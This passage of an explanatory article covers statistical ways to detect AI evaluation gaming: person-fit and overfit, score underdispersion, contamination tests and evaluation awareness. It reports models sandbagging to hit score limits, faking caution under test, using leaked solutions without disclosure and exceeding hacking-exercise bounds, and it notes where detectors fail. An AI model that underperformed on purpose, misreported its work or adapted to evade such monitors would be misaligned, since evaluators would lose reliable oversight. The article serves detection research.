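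The probability of 11100 is therefore 0.93 × 0.83 × 0.64 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 24%. The probability of 00111 is 0.07 × 0.17 × 0.64 × 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.06%. The person-fit statistic l_z starts from the logarithm of this probability, l, and compares it with the average and spread expected at that ability:

l = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

l_z = (l − expected l) / standard deviation of l

x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In this example, the expected value of l is −2.53 and its standard deviation is 1.11. Rasch analysts more often use infit, which divides the squared gaps between actual and expected answers by their expected total:

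infit = Σ (x − P)² / Σ P(1 − P)

Its expected value is 1.

| Answers, easiest question first | Probability | l_z | Infit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11100 | 24% | +1.0 | 0.43 |
| 11010 | 9% | +0.1 | 1.02 |
| 00111 | 0.06% | −4.4 | 3.23 |

A strongly negative l_z or a high infit indicates misfit, meaning the answers are too erratic for the estimated ability. Both statistics need questions of varying difficulty, because on a five-question test where all the questions were equally hard, every set of three right answers would be equally probable.

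Analysts don't know a test-taker's true ability, so they estimate it from the same answers they use to compute l_z. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (Sinharay, 2026) explains why this makes l_z vary less than a standard normal distribution, so textbook thresholds flag fewer test-takers than intended. A corrected statistic, l_z*, divides by a smaller standard deviation. The correction is minor here, changing −4.4 to −4.5, but it grows when most questions are too easy or too hard for the test-taker.

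### Answers that are too orderly

No set of answers to these five questions could fit better than 11100, but an honest test-taker of that ability would produce it a quarter of the time. Suppose the test instead has ten questions at each of the five difficulties, and someone gets the 30 easiest right and the 20 hardest wrong. The estimated ability is still 0.59. A test-taker of that ability should miss about six of the 30 easier questions and get about six of the 20 harder ones right. The chance of getting all 30 right and all 20 wrong is about 1 in 1.6 million. Infit is still 0.43, but l_z rises to +3.1.

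Rasch analysts call this form of over-regularity overfit. Linacre and Wright (1994) explain in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics* that perfectly ordered answers are a problem because, if the test is split into an easy half and a hard half, the test-taker appears infinitely able on the first and infinitely unable on the second. The sharp boundary might reflect ability, but it might also come from a time limit, the curriculum or a scanning error.

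Analysts worry much less about overfit than misfit. Linacre and Wright recommend dealing with high fit values first, because low ones make a measurement less precise but don't disturb its meaning. *Diagnosing Person Misfit* describes a screening of US national test data that rejected only answers with an infit above 1.20. But analysts have long known that overfit can have a suspicious cause. Wright's (1991) checklist in *Diagnosing Misfit* suggests looking for collusion when judges' ratings are too unanimous.

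A sandbagging model could produce overfit by choosing a difficulty level, then answering every question below it correctly and failing every question above it. This is a reasonable way to imitate a weaker model, but a weaker model would also miss some easy questions and answer some hard ones correctly.

However, language models can overfit without hiding anything. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b simulate 1,300 Korean adults rating their own computer and phone skills on 14 questions. They compared its answers with a Rasch model fitted to the answers of 6,245 real adults. For 12 of the 14 questions, infit was between 0.45 and 0.68, while the human values ranged from 0.80 to 1.27. When gpt-oss-120b simulated the same person repeatedly, its answers varied only about a third as much as the human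 data implied.

The overfit depended on the human reference. When Song and Hong fitted a separate Rasch model to the language model's own answers, the low infit disappeared because the new estimates of question difficulty absorbed the excess order. An evaluator who calibrates a test on the suspect's answers could miss overfit for the same reason.

### An audit of safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They then used 196 harmful requests from one of these benchmarks, HarmBench, to test whether person-fit could detect evaluation gaming. The correct response to each request is to refuse, so a model's "ability" is how strictly it refuses.

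To create known cases of gaming, the team told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The extra caution applied to every request (uniform), only to the category of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), or only to requests containing a trigger phrase (triggered). The team calls all three variants sandbagging, although the aim was to make the models look safer than usual, not less capable.

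A run counted as suspicious if its l_z was −0.87 or lower, a threshold that flags 10% of the 171 unmodified models with usable answers. Under a standard normal distribution, the threshold for a 10% false-positive rate would be −1.28, so the unmodified models' values were less spread out at the low end. This is consistent with Sinharay's argument about estimated ability, though other features of the data could also contribute.

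| Where the extra caution applied | Runs | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest category of harm (targeted) | 31 | 90% |
| Requests with a trigger phrase (triggered) | 30 | 97% |
| All requests (uniform) | 31 | 35% |

Selective caution stands out because the model refuses some requests that similarly strict models usually accept and accepts others that they usually refuse. Uniform caution mostly produces the ordinary answer pattern of a stricter model. Still, person-fit flagged 7 of 10 uniform runs when the prompt gave the model an incentive to be cautious, compared with 4 of 21 under the other two prompt wordings.

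This audit detects misfit by flagging a model only if its l_z is too low, so a model whose answers were too orderly would pass. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test for overfit, where l_z is too high, so their results do not show whether overfit could reveal gaming.

The second test was designed to detect uniform caution. It estimates a model's ability from 40 questions and compares the result with an earlier estimate for the same model. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69 units, enough to increase the chance of refusing a request with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. The test flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two tests detected 94–97% of runs, whichever requests the caution applied to.

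The second test needs an earlier estimate that was not gamed, and evaluators may not have one for a new model. An honest model can fail either test, so the combined false-positive rate is at least the 10% for person-fit alone. The detection rates are uncertain because each comes from about 30 runs. The 90% for targeted caution, for example, is compatible with a true rate as low as about 74%. All the models were following a prompt, and a model trained to evade the tests might be harder to detect.

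### How weakened models fail

Grouping questions by difficulty and comparing accuracy in each group is a simpler check than l_z. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* with a model they had deliberately weakened. They trained an add-on for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the answers of the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, and could adjust the model's score by changing the add-on's strength. They then compared the weakened model with Qwen3-1.7B on multiple-choice reasoning questions, at about the same overall accuracy.

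| Model | All questions | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89% | 98% | 95% | 62% |
| Deliberately weakened | 75% | 78% | 80% | 41% |
| Genuinely weaker | 73% | 83% | 87% | 15% |

(The difficulty groups leave out questions whose difficulty the team could not estimate, so they do not average to the overall figures.)

The weakened model failed too many easy questions and answered too many hard ones correctly, partly because the add-on made it favour the letter D. Its accuracy varied too little with difficulty, which is again misfit. The gap on hard questions is too large to be chance, but the comparison probably exaggerates it. Gan and colleagues estimated difficulty from the answers of six models, including the genuinely weaker one, so questions that the genuinely weaker model failed were more likely to count as hard.

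The difference did not appear when the questions required the model to call a software tool with the right inputs. On those questions, the weakened model's profile was close to the weaker model's, so a difficulty check would probably have missed the weakening.

Evaluators can also check for consistency without fitting a statistical model. Suppose a language model correctly answers 40 of 100 easy questions on a subject and 60 of 100 hard ones. An honest model should do at least as well on the easy questions, and chance would produce a reversal this large less than once in 300 tests. The difficulty ratings should come from other language models, because questions that people find hard may be easy for a model.

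Another approach is to compare a model's scores on different subjects at the same level of difficulty. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) lists inconsistent performance on equally difficult tasks as a sign of sandbagging. If a model gets 80 of 100 general biology questions right but only 50 of 100 equally difficult ones about dangerous pathogens, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the developer may have caused it by removing that knowledge or training the model to refuse such questions. People show such gaps too, and Linacre and Wright's examples of unusual answer patterns include one for "special knowledge" of certain topics.

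### Ten scores between 49 and 51

A model might also reveal itself by getting nearly the same score every time. It could have a reason to aim for a particular score if evaluators set a limit. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

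Suppose a model takes ten tests, each with 100 new questions drawn at random from a large pool, and scores between 49 and 51 every time. If it can answer half the questions in the pool, its scores should have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The chance of any one score falling between 49 and 51 is 24%, and the chance of all ten doing so is about 1 in 1.9 million. Scores this underdispersed would give an evaluator good reason to suspect that the model was controlling them.

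The calculation depends on drawing new questions at random for each test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from the randomness of the model's answers. Reusing the same questions removes the first part, and setting the temperature to 0 should remove most of the second.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much a model's score varies between runs when the questions stay the same. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems at a temperature of 0.3. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. The usual binomial formula overstated the uncertainty of a score on this fixed set by a factor of about two. If the same held for the 100-question test, the standard deviation would be about 2.5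 instead of 5.

A fixed mix of very easy and very hard questions also makes honest scores steadier, even if the questions are new each time. The table shows how much the evidence against the model depends on the test's design.

| Design of the ten tests | Standard deviation of honest scores | Chance that all ten fall between 49 and 51 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 new questions, drawn at random | 5 | 1 in 1.9 million |
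| The same 100 questions, with some randomness in the answers | 2.5 | about 1 in 3,000 |
| 50 new questions the model gets right 98% of the time and 50 it gets right 2% of the time | 1.4 | about 1 in 20 |
| The same 100 questions and identical answers | 0 | certain, if the first score does |

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) warns that treating reruns of the same questions as independent gives unreliable p-values, and uses temperature 0, where reruns should be identical, as the extreme case. However, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that results still varied between runs at that temperature, so evaluators have to measure the normal variation for each test.

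A sandbagging model would also have difficulty keeping its scores this steady. If it had a fixed probability of deliberately failing each question it could answer, the number of failures would vary by chance and its scores would look normal. To score between 49 and 51 every time, it would have to count its right answers. It could do this if all 100 questions were in one conversation, but evaluators often ask each question separately, and the model then has no memory of its earlier answers.

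### Attempts to hit a set score

Models can aim for a particular average without making their scores unusually steady. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous abilities without losing general performance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* reports that van der Weij and colleagues also showed that a model or the people controlling it could shape its scores almost at will.

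Gan and colleagues found that a simple request did not give this control. They asked two leading models to answer at a given percentage of their ability and compared the results with those of their own adjustable Qwen model.

| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Adjusted Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 72.2% |
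| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | about 36% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested | 23.7% |

Claude and Gemini hardly changed their scores at first, then lowered them far too much. Claude scored 1.2%, or 3 right answers on 250 four-option questions, where guessing would give about 62. Gemini got the same score when asked for 30%. These scores are far below chance, unlike those of Cacioli's small models when told to underperform, so an ordinary below-chance test would flag them.

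The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fell from 96.8% to 32% when it was told to answer like a beginner, and its answers were spread fairly evenly across the four letters. A test of answer-letter entropy would probably not have flagged these answers. But the team could not use such a prompt to choose the score in advance.

The adjusted Qwen model's scores missed their 80% and 60% targets by an average of 1.9 percentage points. This is not evidence of over-regularity, because chance alone would typically cause a miss of two or three points on a 245-question test. The add-on shifts the average score without using a running count of answers, so there is no reason to expect unusually steady scores on new sets of questions.

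### Stopping short of a safety limit

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) studies how a model might behave if a high total score would get it shut down. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain payoffs. Here, the agent goes through 50 rounds of a safety test and chooses one of five actions in each. Every response receives a danger score from 0 to 90. The agent seeks high scores, but if its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. If it stays below the limit, it can act as it likes for a further period after the test.

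The best strategy is often to sandbag. With a limit of 1,000, the agent chose the most dangerous action for roughly the first 5 to 10 rounds, then switched to safer ones to stay below the limit. With a limit of 200, it had to choose safer actions sooner and more consistently.

Dyer and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test to distinguish this from a genuine lack of ability. The test compares how probable the whole sequence of scores is if the agent sandbags optimally with how probable it is if the agent is incompetent and always chooses the least dangerous action.

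The most dangerous action scores 90 with 75% probability, and the least dangerous one with 1% probability. A sandbagging agent that chooses the most dangerous action in its first three rounds has a 42% chance of scoring 90 each time, compared with one in a million for an incompetent agent. Three such scores at the start, followed by a long run of zeros, would therefore be strong evidence of sandbagging. This evidence comes from the change in behaviour and doesn't require the scores to be unusually steady.

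In simulations with 10,000 sequences of each kind, the test distinguished the two kinds almost perfectly when the limit was 500. When the limit was 100, the test was nearly useless if the agent expected even 100 rounds of freedom afterwards. A single score of 90 would use up most of that limit, so a careful agent has to choose the safest action almost from the start, just as an incompetent one does. Dyer and colleagues suggest not letting models know how strict the limit is or how long they might be free to act after passing.

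Nobody can apply this test directly to a language model yet. The evaluator would have to know the agent's possible actions, how likely each is to produce a given score, and what the agent believes about the limit. The test also assumes that an incompetent agent always chooses the safest action, but a real model of modest ability would produce some dangerous answers. A capable agent that knew about the test could also change its strategy, for instance by behaving like an incompetent one from the first round.

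## Memorised tests and behaviour that changes under evaluation

Gaming an evaluation can also make a result too good. A test-taker may have seen the answers beforehand, or may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Leaked answers can make responses clearly too regular. In Chicago, some teachers apparently helped their pupils cheat on standardised tests, which made the pupils' answers too similar.

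### Identical answers in Chicago classrooms

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, examined multiple-choice tests that Chicago pupils in grades three to seven took between 1993 and 2000. The quickest way for a teacher to cheat is to fill in the same run of answers for many pupils. In one suspect class, a large group of pupils gave identical answers to a block of consecutive questions. Its scores had risen by 1.7 school years since the previous test and fell the year after. An ordinary class gained about one school year between tests.

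Identical answers are suspicious only if the pupils were unlikely to give them. Suppose ten strong pupils each have a 90% chance of getting each of five easy questions right. The chance that all ten get all five right is about 1 in 200, which is unremarkable given how many blocks of answers a class contains. But if fifteen weak pupils each have a 30% chance on each of five hard questions, the chance that all fifteen get all five right is less than 1 in 10³⁹. Jacob and Levitt estimated such probabilities from each pupil's background and scores in other years, then searched every class for its least probable block. The calculation treats classmates' answers as independent, which they are not, so they used it only to rank classes.

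They combined this rank with three others. The first measured how strongly the pupils' answers agreed over the whole test, and the second measured whether the agreement was concentrated on certain questions. The third measured whether pupils missed easy questions and answered hard ones correctly, which is the misfit that person-fit statistics detect.

A separate indicator looked for gains that did not last:

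score fluctuation = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)²

Ranks run from 0 to 1. A class at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next scores 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71, while a class in the middle both years scores 0.5.

Either indicator can have an innocent cause. A class's new teacher may be much better than its next one, and pupils who studied the same topics may answer alike. But the two indicators are only weakly related in honest classes. If they were unrelated, 0.25% of classes would be in the top 5% on both. More than 1% were, and Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that 3.4% to 5.6% of classes, depending on the thresholds, cheated on at least one of four tests each year.

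The true figure is probably higher, because the method misses moderate cheating. When Jacob and Levitt changed three consecutive answers to correct ones for a quarter of a class, the method flagged the class only 4% of the time. Changing six answers for half the class raised the detection rate to just under 60%, or 34% if the changes fell on randomly chosen questions. When they simulated a good teacher who raised scores by the same amount, the method wrongly flagged the class 2% of the time.

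In 2002 the school system let Jacob and Levitt check their results by retesting classes under supervision. According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, the retest covered 117 classes, 76 of them suspected of cheating. These are the reading results, in points on the test's standard scale:

| Classes | Gain from 2001 to the first 2002 test | Change on the retest a few weeks later |
|---|---|---|
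| Suspicious answers and large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers and ordinary gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Ordinary answers and large gains | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Unusually large gains tend to shrink on a second test even when they are genuine. That cannot explain the difference here, because classes with large gains and ordinary answers kept their gains. The suspicious answers identified the false gains, including some that had looked normal.

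Jacob and Levitt deliberately ignored another regularity. In many classes, nearly every answer sheet ended with a long run of one letter, such as B or D. Teachers had probably filled in the blanks or told pupils to do so. Since wrong answers carried no penalty, a teacher could defend the instruction as sensible advice.

### The published order of a benchmark

A language model can learn leaked test answers without anyone intending to cheat. Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes many benchmarks (published sets of test questions), and their filters let some through, which is called contamination. It doesn't necessarily make a model's answers look odd, since a memorised correct answer is the same as one the model worked out.

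Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, looked for a regularity in a language model's predictions. A model that has memorised a benchmark file will assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in another order. If the published order was random, a model that never saw the file should give it no higher probability, on average, than any other order.

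The tester joins the questions into one long text, calculates the probability that the model assigns to it, and repeats this with the questions shuffled m times:

p = (number of shuffles more probable than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

With 99 shuffles, p is 0.01 if the published order is more probable than every shuffle, and 0.04 if three shuffles are more probable than the published order. However thoroughly the model has memorised the file, p cannot fall below 0.01. A p-value of one in a million would require almost a million shuffles.

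Oren and colleagues avoided this limit by dividing the file into 50 parts. For each part, they subtracted the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the published order, then tested whether the average difference across the parts was above zero. Small but consistent differences can produce a very low p-value.

They tried both versions on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, after planting ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions in its training data:

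| Copies in the training data | Test sets | p-value, whole file (100 shuffles) | p-value, file in 50 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 to 0.54 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 2 in 100 billion or lower |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 0.01 | practically 0 |

In a further experiment, the limit of reliable detection was about four copies. Larger models memorise more, so the test may be more sensitive for them. But the test requires the probability that a model assigns to a given text, which developers of commercial models often do not provide.

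Oren and colleagues then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. With nearly 40 tests, chance alone would produce at least one value that low about 4% of the time.

The test gives false alarms when the published order is not random. In MMLU, a widely used benchmark, 14 of the 57 files triggered the test on models that could not have seen them. Numbered questions or adjacent duplicates are enough to cause a false alarm.

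Non-random order may also explain why later results differed so much. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the test to benchmarks in many languages and reported contamination in every model except one. One of those benchmarks, XQuAD, groups questions about the same paragraph together. Any competent model will predict a question better after another on the same subject, so shuffling lowers the probability it assigns to the file even if it has never seen the file. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) counted any p-value below 1/(1 + r) = 0.0013 as contamination, where r is the number of shuffles. That is the lowest possible p-value in the simple version of the test, so the rule can work only with the version that divides the file, for which the threshold has no particular justification.

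The ordering test can also miss contamination if training presents the test items in a different order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on how the company tested the model, corrects an earlier statement that the model was trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Anthropic had actually reshuffled the public training and test puzzles together and trained on part of the mixture. An ordering test would probably not detect this, because the model never saw the puzzles in their published order. Anthropic's reported scores came from a separate set of puzzles that it had not used for training.

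Models can also find leaked answers during a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes programming tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for example in an earlier change that someone had reversed. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. An evaluator could look for copying by checking whether a model's programs match the official solutions more closely than independently written programs do. Anthropic instead checked whether the model disclosed its source, which is a better test of honesty because copying may be acceptable if the user knows about it.

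### How well models recognise a test

A model can pass a safety test without having memorised the answers if it recognises the test and guesses what the evaluators want. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like contaminated tests, because good behaviour in them may not carry over to real use.

Evaluation awareness is the ability to distinguish a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it was an evaluation, and scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They chose the questions separately for each model because wording that worked well for one could be nearly useless for another.

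The AUC, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did best.

Some of this ability may come from recognising a writing style. In a separate experiment, all six models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a conversation explained 11% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would explain none. Li and colleagues therefore recommend taking real conversations from the same family of models as the one under test. Their results show only what models can do when asked, and a model could pretend not to recognise a test.

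Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test by examining its activations, without asking it anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 200 test prompts and 200 prompts from real users. In every model tested, the probe on the best layer distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an AUC above 0.7.

Developers usually count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, the model mentioned this in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. The earlier GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% at its second-highest setting. Rates can be much lower in other tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the language model Beam mentioned being tested about as often in safety tests as in ordinary use, except in a test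 of attempts to bypass its safeguards.

A model that does not mention the test may still have recognised it. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into words to examine a simulated conversation between Mythos 5.1 and an emotionally dependent user. Nothing in the conversation referred to grading, and the model behaved well. But at several points the tool described the model's internal state as that of a model writing for a score. The tool's descriptions are generated text, so they are weaker evidence than a direct statement in the model's reasoning would be.

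### How recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour, so researchers can suppress the recognition to see whether it makes a difference. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the activations associated with evaluation awareness changed safety-related behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes a similar result for written reasoning, where removing thoughts about being tested can increase covert misbehaviour. This suggests that ordinary tests sometimes make models look safer than they are. However, altering activations or reasoning may have other effects, so the resulting behaviour may not be what the model would do in real use.

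Other evidence suggests that the effect is often small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) summarises earlier research in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between conditions. It also cites a finding that a model's stated awareness of a test has limited influence on its behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

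Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went beyond the exercise, for example by attacking outside software projects, in 60 of 499 runs. This fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. A model that attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake is less dangerous than the raw count suggests, though models have also mistaken real systems for simulations.

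The main alternative to suppressing a model's recognition of a test is to make the test more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had previously given to AI models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol write new endings. Another model simulated the software tools the two models tried to use. A monitor flagged seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's endings and 73 of Sol's.

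The simulation was fairly convincing. A model asked to pick the real ending from each pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Those conversations came from several models, so differences between models explain part of the gap between 9.6% and 0.76%.

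When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness is therefore less likely to explain Astra's advantage, but unstated awareness still could. The result also does not show that either model would behave the same way in real use.

Some evaluators have stopped relying on tests that models recognise. Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because the model recognised the tests so often. Anthropic said it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three (quoted in Willison, 2025).

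### Comparing the variation in tests and in use

Behaviour that changes under evaluation would be a form of over-regularity if a model acted more uniformly in tests it recognised than in ordinary use. A perfect test record is weak evidence of this. For example, GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around a second model that had blocked one of its actions, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. But if Astra's true rate of such attempts were 0.063%, the rate at which it received serious flags in simulated work, more than half of tests with 1,000 runs would record none.

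A proper comparison would present the same requests with and without signs of a test. Otherwise, a difference in the answers might come from the requests themselves. Anthropic's three extreme scenarios consisted of many similar variants, and similar requests tend to produce similar answers whether or not a model recognises them as tests. The model would also have to be the same, because training can reduce the variety of a model's answers both in tests and outside them.

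The evaluator would then have to sample each request several times and compare the variance as well as the mean. For yes-or-no behaviour, the variance of a single answer depends entirely on the mean. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time in real use and 98% of the time in a test, the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.02, but the evaluator learns nothing from this beyond the higher refusal rate.

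Sampling each request repeatedly can reveal a difference that the average refusal rate does not show. Suppose a model refuses 100 borderline requests at an average rate of 80%, both in real use and in a test. In real use, it has an 80% chance of refusing any request each time it receives it. In the test, it follows a fixed rule, always refusing the same 80 requests and never the other 20. With ten samples per request, about 11 requests would get the same decision all ten times in real use, compared with all 100 in the test. With one sample per request, the two conditions would look alike.

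Graded measures, such as a score for how cautious an answer is, allow a direct comparison of variances. If the scores are roughly normal, sampling five answers to each of 100 requests in each condition would give the ratio of the variances a standard error of about 10%. A reduction in variance of a quarter or more would then be hard to attribute to chance.

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's system cards include this comparison, and Li and colleagues did not study behaviour. OpenAI's simulation uses matched tasks, but each model produces only one new ending per task, and the results are rates of misbehaviour. Anthropic scores how similarly a model behaves across repeats of the same or similar scenarios, but only within tests. Person-fit statistics detected models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had told to be extra cautious under test, but mostly because selective caution made their answers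 too erratic. It is not yet known whether models that recognise a test without such instructions become more uniform.

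## Honest causes of regularity and false alarms

Many honest procedures reduce variation, so a model whose answers become more uniform in tests is not necessarily hiding anything. An investigator who overlooks these procedures will choose the wrong reference distribution.

| Honest process | Example | Standard deviation without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | One patient's temperature, averaging 37 °C, on a thermometer that shows only whole degrees | 0.2 °C | 0.1 °C |
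| Stratified sampling | Number of supporters in a poll of exactly 500 women and 500 men, if 90% of women and 10% of men support the proposal | 16 people | 9 people |
| Quality control | Contents of 500 ml bottles, if the factory rejects any that are more than 5 ml off | 5 ml | 2.7 ml |
| Repeated measurement of the same items | Daily average weight of ten patients, if they are the same ten every day | 4.7 kg | 0.3 kg |

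(The last row assumes that weights differ by about 15 kg between patients and by 1 kg from day to day in the same patient.)

Deduplication removes the repeats that chance would produce. A hundred random codes between 000 and 999 include at least one repeat more than 99% of the time, but a database that rejects duplicates never contains any.

Readers of a published table may not know which process produced it. *Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* flagged one study as too regular because the researchers had matched the groups by age and sex, and another because its report labelled proportions as percentages, so both groups seemed to have values near zero.

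### Why language models repeat themselves

Repeated runs of a language model at temperature 0 (also called deterministic or greedy decoding) differ slightly in practice, although they should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending an open Qwen model 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model produced 80 different texts, all with the same first 102 tokens. The texts differed because the server handled varying numbers of requests at once, which changed the order of its additions and therefore the rounding. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were the same.

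Developers also train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and this preference training can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two synonyms. For two possible answers, the best policy under the usual training objective is

new odds = original odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

Here β determines how closely the model must stick to its original behaviour. Suppose a model writes "big" and "large" equally often, and 60% of people prefer "big". The odds that a person prefers "big" are 1.5 to 1. With a β of 0.1, the model's odds of writing "big" would become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so it would write "big" 98% of the time.

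Narrowing can also happen earlier in training. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and then tested some open models after each stage of their training. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers matching the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% to 54% after training on example answers, and only to 58% after preference training. Part of the first increase came from the model learning to answer questions at all. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models have the opposite problem, with output more varied than the text they should imitate.

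### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the similarity of every pair, with 1 as the maximum. When the answers came from one model responding to one request, their average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) also found similarity both within and across models, using 23 models in 13 languages.

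These figures seem high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues report for answers to unrelated requests, partly because any two answers to the same request will have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs also exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so the models are unusually repetitive, but less so than the first comparison suggested.

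Parikh avoided the problem by counting identical words. When asked to "pick a word", the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were "oak", compared with 31% of people's. The human answers came from American students around 2004, and a broader group would probably have given more varied answers.

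An investigator who used the human figures to look for coordination between models would therefore raise constant false alarms. Eight people would all say "oak" about once in 12,000 attempts, while eight models answering independently would do so about two-thirds of the time. Human baselines are also becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned a small pilot because they suspected language models had written most of the submissions.

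### Building a reference from the same model

The reference should come from the same model, or a closely matched one, under the same settings, because even versions of one model can differ greatly. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of Parikh's 96 categories, while the later v3.2 did so in only 7. Answers also depend on the prompt's wording. Requests for "a gemstone" produced "diamond" 30% of the time, while requests for "a precious stone" produced it 88% of the time in a smaller group of models that Parikh tested. Of 25 models that could answer with or without written reasoning, 22 gave more conventional answers with it.

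For a test about dangerous biology, an evaluator could build a reference as follows:

1. Choose harmless biology questions with the same format and similar difficulty, and rotate the answer options in both sets.
2. Run the same version of the model on both sets with the same instructions, temperature, reasoning setting and provider. Alternate between the sets so that changes in server load affect both.
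3. Calculate the chosen statistic, such as the entropy of the answer letters, for each harmless run. These values form the reference distribution.
4. Set the threshold using one batch of harmless runs and measure the false-positive rate on another. It takes 299 runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

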